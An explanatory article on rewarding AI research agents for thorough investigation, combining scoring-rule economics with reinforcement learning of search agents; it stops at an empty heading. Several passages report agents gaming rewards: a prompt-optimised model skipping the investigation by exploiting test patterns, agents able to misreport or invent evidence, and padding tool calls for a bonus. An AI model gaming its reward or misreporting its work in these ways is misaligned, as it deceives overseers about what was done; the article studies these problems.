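# Outcome-only and process-rich rewards for making AI research agents investigate thoroughly

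## What are the two ways of rewarding an investigation?

Outcome-only and process-rich rewards are two ways to pay or train an agent to investigate a question for someone else. An outcome-only reward depends only on how the agent's final answer compares with the truth. A process-rich reward also depends on what happened before the answer, such as what the agent reported while working or which steps it took. The choice matters because investigation takes effort and is hard to judge from outside, so an agent that can get the same reward for investigating less has a reason to do so. Economists have studied this problem in human experts such as forecasters and consultants. Machine-learning researchers now face a version of it with search agents, which are language models that answer questions by repeatedly querying a search engine or document collection.

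### A fraud investigation

Suppose an investor asks an agent whether a company's accounts hide fraud. The investor, who wants the information and sets the reward, is the *principal*. The *agent* reads the records batch by batch and may stop at any point and answer. Reading each batch takes *effort*, which the agent would rather avoid. Whether there is fraud is the *state*. Neither party knows the state at the start, but it comes to light later, and the principal can then score the answer against it. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) uses nearly the same case, in which an analyst searches an acquisition target's financial records for a red flag and has to decide when to give up.

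Some invented numbers help. Say that one company in ten is fraudulent, that each batch of a fraudulent company's records has a one in five chance of showing a red flag, and that honest companies never show one. The agent's *prior*, its probability of fraud before it has seen any evidence, is then 10%. Its *posterior*, the probability after evidence, jumps to 100% if a flag turns up. A batch without a flag lowers the probability a little. It stands at 8.2% after one such batch, 3.5% after five and 1.2% after ten. These figures are the agent's *no-news belief*, what it thinks after working for a while and finding nothing. In Li and Libgober's more general model a flag can also turn up at an honest company. If a batch yields evidence with probability λ₁ when there is fraud and λ₀ when there is none, an empty batch moves a belief of p to

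p(1 − λ₁) / (p(1 − λ₁) + (1 − p)(1 − λ₀)).

An agent that reads ten batches, stopping early if it finds a flag, is right about 99% of the time. An idle agent that reads nothing and always answers "no fraud" is right 90% of the time. When the company is honest, both correctly answer "no fraud", so the principal learns nothing about effort from that result. Their answers can differ only when the company is fraudulent, and even then a wrong answer proves little, because the diligent agent misses about one fraud in nine. An investor who hires an agent to investigate a single company may well never find out which kind it hired.

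Asking the agent to describe its work does not show whether it investigated thoroughly either. Li and Libgober assume that the agent's effort and findings are both private, since recognising a red flag takes expertise, and that the agent can misreport or invent evidence as easily as it can tell the truth. An agent that reports finding nothing can therefore also claim to have read everything, whether or not it did.

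Economists call this problem *moral hazard*: the agent may shirk because the principal cannot observe its effort or judge what the effort was worth. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, restates the economist Bengt Holmström's version of it for language agents working in teams. Effort is worthwhile when it adds more value to the group's output than the time and resources it uses are worth. But an agent that receives only a share of that output gains from the effort only if its share of the added value exceeds the value of that time and those resources, so there is usually some useful work that it gains nothing by doing. When a language model checks a claim, it uses tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) and computing time, and it delays the result. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) also treats the choice of model as hidden. The principal sees the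 quality of the output, but not how many tokens the agent used or whether a cheap model or a capable one did the work.

An agent can also get good results without investigating. In one of Malenfant's experiments, an automatic prompt optimiser raised a model's team success from 22.2% to 100%, while the model almost stopped paying to uncover the hidden fact that success was supposed to depend on. It had picked up a pattern in the test cases that made asking unnecessary.

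### Training by reinforcement

A human analyst reads the contract and decides how hard to work, but rewards mostly affect a language model through *reinforcement learning*. A trainer lets the model attempt a task, scores the attempt and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

A *policy* is the model's rule for choosing what to do next, given all the material it has so far. The network's numerical weights determine that rule, and training changes the weights. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt. *LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) describes a search agent whose policy produces a passage of reasoning and an action at each step. The action either calls a tool, such as a web search or a page reader, or gives the final answer. After a tool call, the policy bases its next step on the earlier material plus whatever the tool returned.

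For each training question, Nong and colleagues sample sixteen trajectories and score each one. They subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that trajectory. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If four of the sixteen trajectories are right, those four get about +1.73 each and the other twelve get about −0.58 each. If all sixteen get the same score, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that question.

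In the fraud case, careful and idle attempts on an honest company all end in a correct "no fraud", so outcome-only training cannot favour the careful ones. On a fraudulent company, an attempt that found the flag earns more reward than those that missed it, and training makes every step of that attempt more likely, including useless queries. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* that the simplest method gives every token in a trajectory the same value. They also found that a search agent often answered correctly when the supporting documents were missing from its collection. In those cases, the reward probably strengthened a guess from memory.

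The simplest method is Search-R1, which *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) treats as the field's reference recipe. Its reward is outcome-only, given solely when the final answer exactly matches the reference answer.

The economic counterpart is a *scoring rule*, a formula that rewards the agent according to one reported belief and the state that turns out to be true. It is similar to an exact-match reward, but the agent reports a probability instead of just an answer, which matters for effort. If one agent puts the chance of fraud at 10% and another has investigated enough to lower it to 1.2%, both will write "no fraud" and receive the same exact-match reward. A scoring rule can give them different rewards.

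### Three meanings of "process"

The word "process" covers at least three arrangements, and much confusion in comparing results comes from running them together.

In Li and Libgober's model, process means what the agent reports during the investigation. The analyst may claim fraud at any date before the deadline, and such a claim is an *intermediate report*. The principal still sees none of the records and still pays only once the truth is known, but can now vary the reward according to when the claim arrives. The agent can respond by withholding a finding until the terms are more favorable. Li and Libgober compare this arrangement with a single report at the end and ask which can keep the agent working longer while it finds nothing.

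Machine-learning researchers usually use *process rewards* to mean grades that the trainer gives to individual steps. In *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) grade three kinds of step: writing a query, extracting evidence from the results, and composing an answer. To grade a step, they let a model continue from that point several times and score how well each final answer matches the reference. They multiply each score by a constant factor below one for every step the attempt took, then average the results. With a factor of 0.9, a right answer counts for 0.73 if it took three steps and 0.53 if it took six.

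The grades in that scheme need an answer key, so they are the outcome reward traced back to the steps that led to it. They also favour short investigations, because Zhang and colleagues designed them to encourage efficient search. A process-rich reward can therefore still push an agent to investigate less. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists both faithfulness and efficiency as things that process-level rewards can improve, but a thorough investigation may need to be less efficient.

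A trainer can also pay for visible activity, such as the number of searches. Nong and colleagues do this with a bonus on top of the score for the answer:

bonus = min(0.005 × number of tool calls, 0.15) × answer score.

A fully correct answer scores 0.9, so ten tool calls add 0.045 and thirty add 0.135, after which further calls add nothing. A wrong answer earns no bonus, however many calls the agent makes. Nong and colleagues make the bonus depend on the answer's score because an unconditional bonus could teach the agent to make redundant calls just for the reward. Their rule still seems to leave some of that incentive when the answer is correct, since an agent that has its answer after five calls can increase its reward by making another twenty-five. A separate penalty for repeated content limits the crudest padding.

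In an older usage, the research organisation Ought distinguished process-based systems, in which people directly supervise reasoning steps they can understand, from outcome-based systems, which developers optimise end to end on final results. Ought was concerned partly about safety, because a system trained on outcomes may learn to game the outcome measure, and partly about tasks such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions, which may have no outcome to train on. Process-based supervision in this sense is closest to step grades, except that it relies on human judgement of the reasoning and does not need an answer key.

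The economic theory mainly concerns intermediate reports, while most of the experiments on search agents concern process rewards. A result about one does not automatically apply to the other, because the principal knows different things in the two settings. An intermediate report is a claim by an interested party, so the difficulty is rewarding honesty and hard work at the same time. With a process reward, the trainer can read the step itself, so honesty is hardly an issue and the difficulty is grading the step correctly. Li and Libgober prove that for some kinds of evidence, a single final report draws out as much effort as any schedule of reports could. Nobody in their model can see a query, so the theorem does not show whether grading queries helps, and an experiment in which graded queries raise accuracy would not contradict it.

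### What an agent would do, and what a model learns

Two questions therefore need separate evidence. One is about *incentive*: what would a fully informed, self-interested agent do under a given reward?

In the fraud example, suppose a right answer adds 1 to the agent's payoff and each batch it reads subtracts 0.01. Reading one more batch raises the chance of a right answer by one fifth of the current probability of fraud. For the first batch that increase is 0.02, twice the 0.01 subtracted. After four empty batches, the agent's estimate of the probability of fraud has dropped to about 4.4%, so another batch would add less than 0.009 and the agent stops. An agent that does this catches 59% of the frauds. If the principal wanted it to read ten batches, this reward is too weak, even though the agent understands it correctly.

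The calculation assumes that the agent has the odds, the effort required and the reward, and bases its decision on nothing else. A model in training may not have this information. What it learns depends on which trajectories it happens to produce and which of them score above the rest. If it never reads past the second batch in sixteen attempts, the scores contain no information about what a third or fourth would have revealed, and a reward that would lead a calculating agent to read further doesn't change the model's behaviour. The other question is therefore what behaviour a model *learns* when it trains on a given reward.

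*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that, in the policy-gradient methods common in training language models, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and need not become something the agent wants. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may become good at noticing rubbish and picking it up without ever pursuing the reward itself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that training selects patterns inside the model by the behaviour they cause, and that quite different motives can cause the same well-rewarded behaviour. A model that reads ten batches of records might want the truth or a high score, or it might simply have a habit of reading ten batches. Its behaviour on the training questions wouldn't show which. If a company's first red flag were in batch fifteen, a model with only the habit would miss it, while one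 that wanted the truth might keep reading and find it.

Incentives can still matter to trained models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what successive versions of an OpenAI model believed their grader rewarded, and found that later versions followed those beliefs more closely than earlier versions did. Such a model at least partly resembles the theory's calculating agent.

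Economists normally take an agent's preferences as fixed and design the payment around them. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that training an AI system can change the preferences themselves. A model rewarded for careful reading for long enough may keep reading carefully even where no reward would justify the effort. Training could equally create a habit of stopping early that a better-designed reward is slow to change.

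## How must a final answer be scored to make effort worthwhile?

A principal who sees only the final answer and the truth can choose only the formula that turns them into a reward. That formula must make honest reporting the agent's best choice and make investigating more worthwhile than guessing. Many formulas that encourage honesty do poorly at encouraging investigation. The simplest models show why, using an agent that decides only whether to spend effort on a fixed piece of evidence before answering.

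### Honest reports

A scoring rule is *proper* if an agent expects the highest payment when it reports its true belief, whatever that belief is. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier rule. Label the two possible states 1 and 0, and let r be the probability that the agent reports for state 1. The agent receives

1 − (state − r)².

If an agent believes state 1 has probability q and reports r, its expected score is 1 − q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r². The derivative with respect to r is 2(q − r), so the expected score rises while r is below q and falls once r is above q. The agent therefore maximizes its expected score by reporting r = q.

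Some natural-looking formulas fail this test. Suppose the principal sets the reward at 1 minus the distance between the report and the state, without squaring it. An agent with a belief of 0.6 then expects 0.52 if it reports 0.6 and 0.6 if it reports 1, so it does best by claiming certainty.

Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that proper scoring rules correspond to convex functions, and *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) starts from this result. Each possible report amounts to a bet that pays one sum in state 1 and another in state 0, so its expected value is a straight line when plotted against the agent's belief. An agent that always picks its best bet gets the value of the highest line at each belief. The upper edge formed by these lines is convex, meaning it can run straight or bend upwards but never downwards. Its height at belief q, written U(q),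 is the expected payment to an honest agent with that belief.

The construction also works in reverse. Take any convex curve U, draw the line that touches it at the reported belief r, and pay the height of that line at whichever end, 0 or 1, turns out to be the true state:

payment = U(r) + U′(r) × (state − r).

The result is a proper rule, because a line that touches the curve at some other belief lies on or below the curve at the agent's actual belief. Designing a proper rule therefore means choosing the shape of a curve. For the quadratic rule, the curve is U(q) = 1 − q(1 − q), a shallow bowl with its lowest point at q = 1/2.

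### The gain from looking

An agent that does no work reports its prior p and expects U(p). An agent that investigates ends up with one of several posteriors and expects the average of U over them. Investigating is worthwhile when

average of U(posterior) − U(prior) > cost of effort.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) looks for the scoring rule that maximizes the agent's gain from doing the work. A principal who does not know how much gain the agent needs for the work to be worthwhile has good reason to want this rule, because a larger gain is more likely to be enough.

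The posteriors always average out to the prior, because an agent that expected the evidence to raise its belief should have raised it already. Since U is convex, the gain from looking is never negative, but it can easily be zero. This happens if U is a straight line over the whole range of beliefs that the evidence can produce, because the average of U then equals U at the average. The gain is also zero if the evidence never changes the belief. In that case, no payment scheme can motivate the agent to acquire the evidence, as Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022) note in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*.

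Without limits on the payments, no rule would be best, because multiplying every payment by ten multiplies the gain from effort by ten. A principal with unlimited money could make any informative work worthwhile under a rule with some curvature in the right place. Li and colleagues therefore require every payment to lie between 0 and 1. The lower limit is needed because unlimited fines could also create unlimited incentives. Liu and Saona add that limiting only the average payment would still allow enormous payments in unlikely states. The logarithmic rule, which *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) lists beside the quadratic rule as a standard example, breaks these limits because it pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened, which has no lower bound.

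### A review that raises suspicion

The investor's problem shows how much the choice of curve matters. Suppose one company in ten is fraudulent, as before, but the agent can now do only one complete review or none, and the review's findings are less conclusive than the earlier red flags. The review raises suspicion about every fraudulent company and about one honest company in six. Let state 1 mean that the accounts are honest, so the prior is 0.9. With probability 0.25 the review raises suspicion, and the agent's belief that the accounts are honest falls to 0.6. With probability 0.75 it clears the company, and the belief rises to 1.

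The table compares three rules, all with payments between 0 and 1. The first pays 1 for correctly guessing "honest" or "fraud". The third is a V-shaped scoring rule with its kink at the prior.

| Rule | Expected payment with no review | After suspicion (belief 0.6) | After clearance (belief 1) | Average with review | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
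| Quadratic | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| V-shaped, kink at 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.083 |

A reward for the right answer motivates work only when the work might change the answer. Even a suspicious company is more likely honest than not, so an agent rewarded for a correct guess will answer "honest" whatever it finds and has no reason to carry out the review. The review could still be valuable to the investor, who might go ahead with a purchase at a 10% risk of fraud but withdraw at 40%.

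The quadratic rule does reward the review, because a more accurate probability raises the expected score even when the likelier state stays the same. The gain always equals the variance of the posteriors, which here is 0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.03.

The V-shaped rule offers the agent two bets. A report below 0.9 is a bet on fraud and pays 1 if the company is fraudulent. A report of 0.9 or more is a bet on honesty and pays one ninth if the company is honest. If the agent skips the review, each bet has an expected payment of 0.1. A suspicious review raises the expected payment from betting on fraud to 0.4, and a clean one raises the expected payment from betting on honesty to 0.11. If the review costs the agent 0.05, the agent does it only under this rule, not the other two. This rule also costs the investor much less than the others, with an average payment of 0.18.

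### Why the V shape is best

Li and colleagues prove that no proper rule with payments between 0 and 1 gives a larger gain than a V with its kink at the prior. They take any permitted curve U and draw two straight lines connecting its points at beliefs 0, the prior, and 1. Because the curve is convex, the lines lie on or above it everywhere, and they meet it at the prior. Replacing the curve with the lines therefore leaves the idle agent's payment unchanged and does not lower the payment at any posterior.

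The replacement also fits within the same budget. In each state, payments differ most between an agent that was certain of the truth and one that was certain of the opposite. That difference depends on the slopes at the two ends of the curve. Straightening the curve brings those slopes closer together, so the difference can only shrink.

The two arms of the best V differ in slope by 1/max(p, 1 − p), which is the most the budget allows, and the gain is

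average of max(posterior − p, 0) / max(p, 1 − p).

For the company review this is 0.75 × 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.083. The formula also shows that the gain under any bounded reward is at most one half, which requires an even prior and conclusive evidence. With a prior of 0.9, even a review that always revealed the truth would give a gain of only 0.1. If the effort of such a review outweighed a tenth of the maximum reward, no scoring rule could make it worthwhile. Effort on questions with predictable answers is hard to motivate under any rule, because an agent can already do well by guessing.

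Rewarding a correct guess is itself a V-shaped rule, with its kink at one half. When a question's two answers are initially equally likely, it gives as large a gain as any rule can. It fails in the company review because both posteriors, 0.6 and 1, lie on the same side of the kink, where the curve is straight and investigating brings no expected gain.

To place the kink, the principal needs to know the prior but not how informative the evidence is. A small mistake reduces the gain from the review only a little. With the kink at 0.85, for example, the gain falls from 0.083 to 0.074, though with the kink at 0.6 or lower the gain disappears. Li and colleagues show that an error in the prior reduces the gain by at most three times the size of the error, and that the principal can estimate the prior from past cases.

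A principal who does not know the prior can fall back on the quadratic rule, but if the best V would give a gain of g, the quadratic rule can give as little as g². A possible gain of 0.1 might shrink to 0.01. Li and colleagues prove that no other rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than a fixed multiple of g². Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, also study a principal who does not know what kind of evidence the agent can obtain, and find that the quadratic and logarithmic rules each give the best worst-case result under certain conditions.

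Another drawback of the V is that it is proper only in the weak sense that no report beats the truth, though other reports can tie with it. An agent with a belief of 0.6 receives the same payments whether it reports 0.6 or 0.3, since both are bets on fraud, so the investor can infer only that the belief is below 0.9. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a small amount of a rule like the quadratic makes the truth the single best report, with almost no loss of incentive. But the penalty for misreporting is then also small, and an agent that chooses its report a little carelessly might not respond to it.

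### Paying for precision

The V has all its curvature at one belief, so it suits a principal who wants the agent to do one known piece of work much better than one who wants the agent to keep refining an estimate.

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, model a weather forecaster who can run as many simulations as it likes at a fixed cost each. The chance of rain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each simulation works like one flip of a coin with that chance of landing on "rain". The principal later sees only whether it rained. After n simulations the forecaster's belief is close to the true chance p, and one more simulation moves it by a distance on the order of 1/n. A small movement along the curve U gains the forecaster something only if the curve bends there. The expected gain from one more run is approximately

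U″(p) × p(1 − p) / (2n²),

where U″ measures the curvature. The forecaster stops when this falls to the cost c of a run, which happens at about √(p(1 − p)U″(p) / 2c) runs. Four times the curvature buys twice as many simulations.

A V-shaped rule would perform badly here. If the kink were at 0.5 and the forecaster's belief had settled at, say, 0.7, another simulation would almost never move the belief across the kink, so the forecaster would stop with a rough estimate. A rule that rewards precision has to be curved everywhere the truth might lie. Neyman and colleagues rank rules by an index. When the aim is a small squared error, the index is the integral of √(x(1 − x)/U″(x)) over all beliefs x from 0 to 1, and a lower index means more accurate forecasts. The ranking is exact only as the cost of a simulation approaches zero, but in their own simulations it was also reliable at more practical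 costs.

Neyman and colleagues also limit rewards differently, fixing the average reward at 1 for a perfectly informed forecaster and 0 for an uninformed one, without capping individual rewards. Li and colleagues note that when information takes almost no effort to gather, the forecaster learns almost everything under any of these rules, so the choice of rule affects only how quickly a small remaining error shrinks. When gathering evidence takes a lot of effort, the choice can determine whether the agent does any work.

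An earlier model by Kent Osband, from 1989, also produced a quadratic payment. In his model, each unit of precision costs the forecaster the same amount, and the principal wants to minimise the expected squared error plus the expected payment. According to Li and colleagues, the quadratic form depends partly on further restrictions that Osband placed on the rule.

When the answer is a number, such as next week's electricity demand, a much cruder reward can be best. In Wu (2026), *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, the agent observes the true number plus a random error and can make the error smaller through effort. The principal wants the estimate to be as precise as possible and has a fixed budget with no other use. Wu considers paying the entire budget if the report is within some distance d of the truth and nothing otherwise. For most common error distributions, including the bell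 curve, no other payment scheme gets the agent to choose a higher precision, no matter how much effort precision takes.

Extra precision makes small errors more likely and large ones less likely, so paying for small errors favours a precise agent over a sloppy one, and paying for large errors does the opposite. Wu's exact condition uses the elasticity of the error distribution, −xφ′(x)/φ(x), where φ(x) is the relative likelihood of an error of size x. This elasticity is the percentage by which the likelihood falls when x grows by one percent. The all-or-nothing prize is best for every cost function exactly when the elasticity, once it has risen above 1, never falls again. For a standard bell curve the elasticity is x², which keeps rising with x, so the condition holds.

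If the distance d is too small, even a diligent agent will usually miss and may refuse the job, but if d is too large, a sloppy agent will win as well. When the error follows a bell curve, Wu's solution never sets d below one standard deviation of the error the agent is meant to achieve, so an agent that does the intended work wins at least about 68% of the time.

### Agents that dislike risk

Most of these results assume that the agent cares only about its average payment. Liu and Saona show that without this assumption, an agent can easily prefer to misreport its beliefs. Suppose the quadratic rule pays up to 100 and an analyst believes that a project has a 0.75 chance of success. The truthful report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 for certain. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 0.5, so the quadratic rule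 is not proper for that analyst.

Liu and Saona assume that the utility of a payment z is −e^(−θz), where a larger θ means stronger risk aversion. If the principal knows θ, Savage's characterization holds almost unchanged once each payment s is replaced with e^(−θs), which is smaller when the payment is larger. A rule is then proper exactly when the transformed payments are the touching lines of a concave rather than convex curve. The best curve for motivating effort is an upside-down V with its peak at the prior.

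The payments behind that curve can be very different from the earlier ones. For example, a risk-averse agent might value an even chance of 1 or nothing at about 0.42 instead of 0.5. Under the original V-shaped rule, this agent would do the company review at a cost of up to about 0.061, compared with 0.083 for an agent indifferent to risk. Liu and Saona's formulas give a better rule for the risk-averse agent. A report below 0.9 pays 1 if the company is fraudulent and about 0.85 if it is honest, while a report of 0.9 or more pays 1 if the company is honest and nothing if it is fraudulent. Under this rule, the agent would do the review at a cost of up to about 0.114.

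Risk aversion now helps the principal. An agent that skips the review must either accept the safer, lower payment or take a 10% risk of getting nothing. Reviewing lets the agent learn when that risk is absent, and a cautious agent will put in more effort to find out. The average payment also rises from 0.18 to about 0.98, but Liu and Saona's principal wants only the strongest incentive within the cap and does not mind the expense.

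More risk aversion does not always make an agent more willing to look at the evidence. In another of their examples, the prior is one half, the evidence moves the belief to 0.25 or 0.75, and a correct guess pays 1. The highest cost at which the agent will look is 0.25 if it is indifferent to risk and 0.263 if it is moderately averse, but it approaches zero as the aversion becomes extreme. This is because an agent that looks can still guess wrong and end up with nothing, and an extremely risk-averse agent cares about little besides that outcome.

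A principal who does not know how risk-averse the agent is has fewer options. Liu and Saona prove that only two kinds of rule are proper at every degree of risk aversion, apart from some freedom in what a report of complete certainty pays. Under the first, the payment does not depend on the report. The second pays a fixed higher amount if the state that the agent called more likely occurs, and a fixed lower amount otherwise. This second rule is the earlier reward for a correct guess, which gave the agent no reason to review the company.

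One solution is to pay the agent in lottery tickets. A score of 0.76 then earns a 76% chance of a fixed prize instead of 0.76 in money. Only two outcomes are possible, so the agent wants the highest chance of winning, whatever its attitude to risk. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that such rules keep truth-telling optimal without assuming anything about risk attitudes, as long as the prize is worth the same to the agent in every state. Economists still debate whether people treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chance of winning.

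### One report on many questions

A research report usually answers more than one question. Li and colleagues show that scoring each answer and taking the average, the obvious approach, can waste nearly all of the incentive for effort.

Suppose a report covers ten yes-or-no questions, each with a prior of one half. The agent can make a single effort, which reveals each answer with probability one tenth, independently of the others. Most of the time it will learn one or two answers, and sometimes none. If the principal pays a tenth of the budget for each correct answer, an idle agent expects to earn half the budget. Effort raises the chance of getting each question right from 0.5 to 0.55, so it raises the expected payment by only 5% of the budget. With n questions and a 1/n chance of learning each answer, the gain is 1/(2n) of the budget, which approaches zero as the report gets longer.

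The linked rule lets the agent choose which question the principal will score and puts the whole budget on that one. An idle agent still expects 0.5, but an agent that has learned even one answer chooses that question and receives 1. The chance of learning at least one answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the gain is about 0.33, more than six times the gain from averaging. The gain never falls below ½(1 − 1/e), about 0.32, however many questions there are. The linked rule does better because averaging reserves part of the budget for every question, including the many about which the agent learned nothing.

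When the questions have different priors, the agent maximizes its expected score by choosing the question where its findings are most surprising. If the prior on a question is p and the posterior is q, the V-shaped rule adds |q − p| / (2 max(p, 1 − p)) to the expected score. Li and colleagues apply this to students who grade each other's work against a list of criteria. Suppose 95% of submissions meet one criterion. A student who becomes certain that a submission meets it adds only 0.026 to the expected score, while one who becomes certain that it fails adds 0.5. The rule therefore rewards students mainly for finding rare mistakes.

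This rule always achieves at least one eighth of the largest possible gain, even when the answers to different questions are related. The principal needs to know only the priors to use it. The rule is optimal when the evidence is symmetric, as in the ten-question example. Averaging has no such guarantee, because its shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of questions.

The linked rule requires the principal to learn the true answer to whichever question the agent picks. If the principal can check only some of the questions and chooses them at random, the incentive is multiplied by the chance of a check. Li and colleagues observe that checking one randomly chosen item amounts to averaging, and leave open whether another rule could reduce checking without weakening the incentive so much.

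### When each question takes separate work

In the ten-question example, a single effort covered the whole report, but more often the agent can research some questions and skip others. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies this case. Each task has two equally likely answers, and working on it costs the agent c and reveals the answer with probability p. The principal values some tasks more than others and can pay at most 1 in total.

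Even a single task needs a budget of 2c/p, where c is the cost of the work and p is the probability that it succeeds. The cheapest rule pays c/p for "don't know" and 2c/p for a correct answer. An idle agent expects c/p whether it admits ignorance or guesses. Working raises its expected payment by exactly c, which just covers the cost. If work costs 0.1 and succeeds half the time, the principal must have 0.4 available, whereas a principal who could observe effort directly would need only 0.1.

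With several tasks, rewarding a single discovery creates a new problem, because each task the agent works on makes the others less necessary. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with a one in ten chance of success, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if it reports at least one answer and makes no mistakes. Work on the tenth task matters only if the other nine revealed nothing, which happens 39% of the time. The agent will therefore do all ten only if the effort each requires, measured in units of reward, is at most about 0.019, compared with 0.05 if it were working on just one. This reward still supports more effort than averaging, which would limit it to 0.005 per task.

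Finding the best scoring rule for an arbitrary list of tasks is computationally intractable (NP-hard), so Hartline and colleagues look for simple rules that come reasonably close. One rule adds up the separate scores, shifts the total and cuts it off at 0 and at the budget. It works well when each task needs only a small part of the budget, because the total is then fairly predictable and rarely reaches the cut-offs. The other rule gives the full reward once the agent has answered a set number of questions without a mistake. It suits tasks that take a lot of effort relative to their chance of success, where discoveries are rare and the total score is unpredictable.

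Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of these two rules always secures at least 1/1091 of the value that the best possible rule would. This fraction comes from worst-case estimates, so it is a poor guide to performance on an ordinary set of tasks. It matters because it stays the same however many tasks there are, whereas the shortfall from plain averaging in Li and colleagues' model can grow without limit. A larger budget gives a stronger guarantee. With 11 units instead of 1, the capped total gets the agent to do work at least as valuable as a principal with 1 unit could obtain by watching the agent directly.

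A similar guarantee holds when the agent takes the tasks one at a time and decides after each result whether to continue. Hartline and colleagues assume only that the agent never stops while one more task would, on its own, be worth the effort. They do not assume perfect planning, which could be computationally intractable.

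## When do reports along the way draw out more effort?

Li and Libgober identify three cases in which a single final answer draws out as much effort as any schedule of reports: any finding settles the question, only one kind of finding can turn up, or finding nothing leaves the agent's belief unchanged. Many investigations fit none of these cases. A company's records may contain both red flags and reassuring documents, either kind can mislead, and finding neither after a long search can change the agent's belief. Li and Libgober prove that in some such investigations, a principal who accepts intermediate reports can keep the agent working longer than one who waits for a single report at the end.

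### A search that can point either way

Their numerical example can be read as a fraud investigation. The prior probability that the company is fraudulent is 2/3, and the agent can work for up to ten periods. In each period, the agent finds a red flag with probability 1/3 if the company is fraudulent and 1/10 if it is honest, or a reassuring document with probability 1/10 if it is fraudulent and 1/5 if it is honest. The first finding of either kind ends the search.

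A period is therefore empty with probability 17/30 at a fraudulent company and 7/10 at an honest one, so each empty period multiplies the odds of fraud by about 0.81. The odds start at 2 and fall to about 0.24 after ten empty periods, so the no-news belief is then 0.19.

| Empty periods so far | No-news belief in fraud | Belief if a red flag comes next | Belief if a reassuring document comes next |
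|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

In the first period a reassuring document leaves the agent at even odds, but in the tenth it makes the agent 87% sure that the company is honest. No reward works well in both periods. Suppose the agent ends its search by claiming "fraud" or "honest", and a correct claim of fraud earns a reward of 1. The next table shows how much one period of work adds to the agent's expected reward under three rewards for claiming "honest".

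| Reward for claiming "honest" | Gain from working in the first period | Gain from working in the tenth period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if honest, 0.5 if fraudulent | 0.078 | 0 |
| 1 if honest, 0 if fraudulent | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 if honest, 0 if fraudulent | 0 | 0.054 |

At the start, an idle agent can claim fraud and expect a reward of 0.67. Finding a reassuring document is therefore useful only if claiming honesty earns a high reward even when fraud and honesty are equally likely, as it does in the top row. After nine empty periods, the agent already thinks the company is probably honest. If the reward for "honest" were still high, the agent would claim honesty whatever it found in the tenth period, so it has a reason to keep looking for red flags only if that reward is small.

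The principal would therefore like to offer the top row early and the bottom row late. With only one report at the end, any agent could choose either offer, and one that had found nothing for nine periods would claim to have found a reassuring document in the first. Li and Libgober call this backdating. With timed reports, the generous early offer expires, so an agent cannot claim it later.

Li and Libgober use linear programming to find the best contract with timed reports and the best with a single report. With every reward limited to between 0 and 1, they calculate that timed reports sustain the ten-period search up to a cost of about 0.0495 per period, while a single report sustains it only up to about 0.0408.

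Those limits look too high for ten full periods of work. To make the tenth period worth 0.0495, the reward for a correct claim of fraud in that period must be at least 0.92. If the reward is 1, an agent that has found nothing in seven periods can expect 0.31 from idling until the tenth and then claiming fraud, but at most about 0.29 from continuing to work. The true limits are probably lower, though the conflict between early and late rewards remains.

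### Why the rewards fall

In the best timed contract, the reward for claiming that the company is honest never rises over time. If it did, an agent could idle, wait for the better terms and then pretend to have found something. Li and Libgober show that the reward falls in a set order. At first the claim pays the full amount if the company is honest and perhaps something if it is fraudulent. The payment in the fraudulent case shrinks to zero before the payment in the honest case starts to fall.

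In the numerical solution, the reward for wrongly claiming fraud after a red flag can increase over time, while the reward for correctly claiming it decreases. By the tenth period, even an agent with a red flag thinks fraud is only 50% likely, so it values some protection against being wrong.

The principal can favour agents that claim early by withdrawing a generous offer as time passes. But an agent that finds something early can always wait to claim it, so the principal cannot reserve a later reward for agents that worked longer.

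Under the best single-report contract, the reward for correctly claiming "honest" is larger when the agent finds a reassuring document later. All the contract's offers are open at once, and an agent that finds the document late is surer that the company is honest, so it picks an offer that gives a larger reward if the company is honest and a smaller one if it isn't. If the principal could tell when each claim was made, it would instead make the reward fall over time.

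A steep schedule of falling rewards can also end the search it was meant to prolong, because an agent that knows the offer is about to get worse has a reason to take it now.

### When a single report must fall short

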